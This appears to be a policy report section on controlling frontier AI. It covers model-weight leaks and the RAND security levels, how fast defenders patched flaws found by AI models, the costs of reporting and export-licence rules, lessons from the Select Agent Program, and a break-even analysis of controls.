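The best-known leaks of model weights came through people who were allowed to use them. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, a version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required hacking, so a developer that shares weights with partners depends on the security and honesty of each partner.

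*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels. Each corresponds to the strongest attacker a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
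| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency on a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The study recommended keeping the weights on a few closely guarded systems, limiting who can read them and reducing the threat from insiders. According to the study, the top level would take years of work and need help from national security agencies.

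One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave a secure system, because model files are so large. At 1 million bytes per second, copying out a model of 6 trillion bytes takes about 69 days, which gives the company time to notice. A user who only wants text barely notices the limit. A thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, but would still need 17 days. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. They don't stop someone who walks out with a disk, so a company also needs physical security.

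The value of this protection depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Preventing a theft preserves a lead of perhaps half a year in hacking ability. That is worthwhile for the newest model, but it makes little sense to guard a two-year-old model to the same standard when better weights are free to download.

### Do six months help defenders?

Even a short delay can be very valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. If a power company repairs a flaw during that time, the flaw stays repaired even after every criminal has a model that could have found it.

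In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already caught up enough to make restricting Mythos pointless. This was slightly premature, since CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out that month, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 followed about two months later. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had four to five months before the weights of a comparable model were public.

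Some of them used the time to patch their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, also says that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

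Volunteers who maintain open-source software were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws that it rated high or critical, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic gave an average repair time of two weeks, which leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only completed repairs. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

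The number of patched flaws across all severities also started low, and then rose slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted Anthropic's figures for 22 May, when maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them. By November, VulnCheck had counted 217 patched flaws, an average of about five more fixes a week. At this rate, maintainers would need almost six years to patch just the flaws that were outstanding in May.

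Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the record misses some repairs, including any that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made quietly to their own products. VulnCheck has found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of recorded fixes. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, and other people may have repaired some of those. But even at twice the recorded rate, maintainers would need almost three years to clear the May backlog.

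In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details. Independent access to the partners' repair figures would settle much of this. Without it, the best conclusion is that the delay helped large companies that control their own code much more than it helped the volunteers whose software those companies also use.

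Early access to the strongest model may not have been the main constraint on fixing software flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies repairing their own code. A defender with enough engineers and a publicly available model could evidently patch more than a volunteer with a list of flaws from Mythos.

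A repair can help attackers if it takes too long to reach users. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends the update to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*) gave GLM-5.3 the published changes and asked it to identify the flaws they fixed. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project. Similar attempts against Google Chrome failed.

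Few attacks on real victims are known so far. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

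Software makers can make better use of any delay by shortening the time between writing a fix and installing it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until an update is ready and moving them from test versions to the public version faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took only 12 hours.

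## What the controls cost and who pays

Controls on AI impose four kinds of burden. Companies spend time and money on compliance, licensing causes delays, some people lose legitimate uses of a model or chip, and whoever grants access gains power over those who need it. In a study of American rules on dangerous pathogens, Berger (2018) similarly separated the direct costs of following a policy from opportunity costs such as abandoned research. Direct costs are easier to count, because companies record what they spend but not the work they never started.

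### Reporting rules

The clearest official estimate of the burden of an AI reporting rule is low. In its proposal for quarterly reports, the Commerce Department estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year and expected no more than 15 companies to be above the thresholds (Federal Register, 2024). If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total cost would be $1 million a year.

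A company would have had to email the department if it planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or if it had or planned a computing cluster equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The department would then have sent the company questions about training, security and safety tests and given it 30 days to answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

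The agency that wanted the information made the estimate, and the rule never took effect, so nobody can compare the forecast with what companies spent. It also covers only the cost of reporting. A law that required safety tests, outside audits or stronger security would cost much more.

ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from a Washington think tank, objected that the reports could especially burden open-source projects, which often don't fit traditional ideas of ownership. A project with contributors in several countries might struggle to decide who should file, but few such projects could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

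### Waiting for an export licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 export license applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 in fiscal 2023. BIS has 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president.

Exporters report long waits for licenses. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports a survey of 31 technology exporters in early 2026. Of those who answered the question, 56% said their reviews took more than 180 days on average, and a third said more than 300. More than half had lost business because of delays. The US-China Business Council (2026) found applications pending for one to two years.

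Both sets of figures could be right. Suppose that 95 of every 100 applications take 40 days and the other five take 400. The average is 58 days, but a company whose products all need the slower review waits more than a year. Until BIS decides those five cases, its average excludes them and is only 40 days.

The survey probably exaggerates the typical wait. Trade associations distributed it, companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply, and about two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry. Sales to China explain only part of the delay. The median review took 210 days for the 20 companies that named China as a main market and 135 days for the seven that did not. Long waits are harder to justify for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, but chip licences for these countries took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry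 data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

A July 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) blames the current leadership of BIS and says the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20% of its staff. But the official average had already risen to 60 days in 2024, before that leadership took over. BIS says a 43-day government shutdown also slowed its work in 2025. A bipartisan bill would require decisions within 90 days and an audit of the review process, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats.

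Even a 90-day wait would be long, given how quickly new AI models are released. A foreign customer who applied for a licence to use GPT-5.6 Sol on the day it became public might have received the licence only after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

### What the June 2026 shutdown cost programmers

The best available measurement of what users lost when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 shows no clear effect. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treats the shutdown as a natural experiment because the government, rather than the programmers, chose the dates. Hua followed 297 people who had used Fable during the three days it was available and compared them with 8,908 people who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never used Fable.

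Programmers on the website GitHub propose code changes as "pull requests", which someone then merges into the project or rejects. Hua measured the share merged within seven days. Access to Fable raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. The Fable users opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the shutdown, compared with 4.8 before Fable came out.

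This measure would miss many kinds of harm. The merge rate was already 92.7% before Fable's release, which left a better model little room to raise it. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of merges were made by the person who opened the pull request, so a merge is weak evidence of quality. Three days was also too short for most people to come to depend on the model. The study doesn't cover security teams that lost Mythos 5, or software companies like Legion LegalTech.

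The shutdown probably didn't hurt most programmers much because they had a good substitute. Fortune reported that Anthropic's older models stayed available. About three-quarters of the Fable users' pull requests during the shutdown named Opus 4.8. But attackers could also use Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws as Fable in Anthropic's tests. Withdrawing a model with no close substitute would hurt its users more, but might also prevent more harm.

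Some losses are smaller but continual, such as the requests that classifiers wrongly block. Nobody seems to have put a total price on them.

### The Select Agent Program

Pathogen research offers better evidence, because American scientists have worked under the Select Agent Program's rules for more than two decades. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces these rules to a 1995 case in which Larry Wayne Harris, a man with microbiology training and ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier. He used a false letterhead that presented his home as a laboratory. No law prohibited him from acquiring the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

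In 1996, Congress passed a law that led to a list of 42 dangerous organisms and toxins, called select agents. From April 1997, any laboratory that sent or received one had to register, but a laboratory that only kept its existing stock did not. After someone posted letters containing anthrax spores in 2001, the FBI asked for the names of all laboratories with the same strain and got a list that was probably incomplete. A 2002 law extended registration to anyone who possessed or used a select agent.

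Besides registering and accepting inspections, a laboratory now has to send the government the names and fingerprints of everyone who needs access. The Justice Department checks whether the law bars any of them, for example because of a serious criminal conviction. At the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people had approval.

At first the same rules applied to every agent on the list, which made research on the less dangerous ones needlessly difficult. The government later created a top tier of 13 agents, including anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus, with stricter security. The list still has gaps, because for genetic material it covers whole genomes but not shorter dangerous sequences, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

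In 2010, Dias and colleagues published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of how the rules had affected research. They counted papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus, excluding types that the rules would not affect, such as reviews, and compared the totals with research funding before and after 2002. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list. Morse gives the results, and the last column is calculated from them.

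| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that the cost of research had risen by perhaps a factor of five for anthrax and two for Ebola. But the cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose, and the select agent rules can't explain that increase. Dividing by it leaves a rise by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

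Even these lower figures reflect more than the effect of the rules. Funding for research on these agents grew after 2001, and some of it may have paid for animal experiments in high-security laboratories, which produce few papers per dollar under any rules. Morse notes that the study did not account for such changes in the type of research. Comparison with *Klebsiella* does little to correct for these changes, because scientists can study it in an ordinary laboratory. The study is good evidence that research became less efficient, but it doesn't show how much of the loss the rules caused.

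Research on the two agents continued under the rules. The number of papers rose markedly after 2002, and more institutions took part. New scientists also started working with the live agents, although many did not stay. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had to spend research money on security upgrades. Still, 93.4% of investigators in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

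The benefits are even harder to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts and one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. That is a good record, but there are no similar figures from before the rules, so nobody knows how many thefts the rules prevented. People with some microbiological training can also isolate many of the listed agents from nature, much as an attacker denied access to a hosted model can download an open-weight one.

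### An approved insider

The anthrax letters infected 22 people, killed five of them and had a direct economic impact of more than $1 billion, according to the National Academies. In 2010, the Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had died in 2008, so he was never tried. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

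If the Justice Department was right that Ivins carried out the attack, checking his identity, employer and need for access would not have stopped him, because he was a qualified scientist with a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. Such checks are useful against outsiders like Harris, but stopping an insider requires continued monitoring after approval.

The rules for the most dangerous agents now require laboratories to keep assessing whether people are suitable, train staff every year to recognise warning signs, and limit access outside working hours. But these assessments can flag innocent people. If they wrongly flagged 1% of the 13,171 people with approval in 2012, they would put about 130 careers in doubt and might not identify any attackers.

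AI providers can monitor insiders more easily than laboratories can. A laboratory can't easily tell that someone has taken a few bacteria, because the remaining ones multiply, but the provider of a hosted model can record every answer an approved customer receives. A customer with a copy of the weights is harder to monitor, more like a scientist with a private culture, so access to weights calls for much stricter vetting than a hosted account.

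### Small firms and gatekeepers

Many compliance costs are roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. If every developer had to spend $2 million a year on staff, audits and security, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $10 million. Investors might reasonably decide not to fund the smaller one.

Experience with export licences suggests that large firms also find it easier to deal with officials. In the CSIS survey, 94% of respondents had full-time compliance staff. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. Smaller firms are less able to do this.

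A high threshold removes much of this objection by exempting small developers. Commerce expected its 2024 reporting rule to apply only to well-funded technology companies. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that leading models soon become ordinary, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate the leading companies rather than individual models. A revenue-based exemption, like the one from the extra duties in California's SB 53, would also help, although small biological models would still need their own rule.

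Shared public testing could lower the cost for developers above the threshold. Suppose a good test of cyber capability costs $5 million to create and $100,000 to run. Ten developers who each created their own would spend $51 million in total. If a public body created one test for all of them, the total would be $6 million, and taxpayers could cover the $5 million for creating it. Developers would also be unable to choose an easy test. However, they would all depend on the judgement of one body.

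Making compliance cheaper does little to limit the power of those who control access. A company that offers its best model only to chosen customers could refuse a competing start-up, or suspend a researcher who publishes embarrassing results about its safeguards. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of governing compute, although they support the general approach.

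Officials with broad discretion can reach very different decisions under the same law. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. In the last three quarters of 2025, the Trump administration granted 16 new ones. The yearly rate fell from about 525 to about 21. This change shows how much a foreign buyer's access depends on who is in office, though the stricter policy may be better for security.

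The United States can also use this power in negotiations. Its AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates let both countries invest in advanced American chips under security conditions. Such conditions can reduce smuggling, but the people affected in other countries cannot vote for the officials who set them.

If US export approval becomes too unpredictable, customers will look for other suppliers. Exporters told CSIS that this is already happening, and a fifth of them were restructuring their business to avoid products in certain control categories. The controls could become less effective by sending business to suppliers they don't cover.

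Sastry and colleagues recommend procedural safeguards and regular reviews of which technologies need control. Ball would divide the power among several private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Developers certified by a body of their choice would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition would limit each body's power, but developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient, so government oversight would have to be strong. Protection from lawsuits would also shift part of the cost of misuse from developers to victims.

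### A break-even calculation

Whether controls are worth their cost depends on how much harm they prevent. If they cost C a year, and an attack that would do harm H has a probability p each year, they break even when they reduce that probability by the fraction:

r = C / (p × H)

Suppose that controls cost $1 billion a year and that an AI-assisted attack would do $500 billion of harm. If the probability of such an attack is 1% a year, the expected harm is $5 billion a year. The controls then break even if they cut the probability by a fifth, to 0.8% a year.

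The table shows the reduction needed under other assumptions, with the same $1 billion cost.

| Yearly probability without controls | Harm of $50 billion | Harm of $500 billion | Harm of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Cannot break even | Cannot break even | 20% |
| 1% | Cannot break even | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |

If an attack would cause $500 billion in damage and had a 0.2% chance of happening each year, even perfect controls would only just pay for themselves. If the chance were 10% a year, controls that barely worked would be well worth their cost. People who agree about a control's cost and effectiveness can therefore disagree about whether to adopt it if they estimate the probability of an attack differently.

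Nobody has measured this probability well, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that it is low. Chatbots based on large language models have been in wide use for about four years. If the yearly risk had been 10% throughout, the chance of four years without an attack would still have been 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 99.6%. The risk also changes as models improve, so past years are a poor guide to the next one.

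The required reduction may also be harder than it looks. If half the risk comes from open-weight models that the controls don't affect, the controls must cut the other half by 40% to reduce the total by 20%. The $1 billion would also have to include the value of delayed and abandoned work, and there is no accepted way to price the concentration of power.

Cheap controls are much easier to justify under this uncertainty. To justify its cost, a reporting rule that costs $1 million a year needs to cut the risk of a $500 billion attack by only 0.02% if the yearly probability is 1%, and by 0.2% if it is 0.1%. Reports could plausibly achieve that by helping officials decide which models to test, though they don't stop attacks by themselves. Broad licensing needs much stronger evidence, because its costs are larger and fall on many people who pose no danger.
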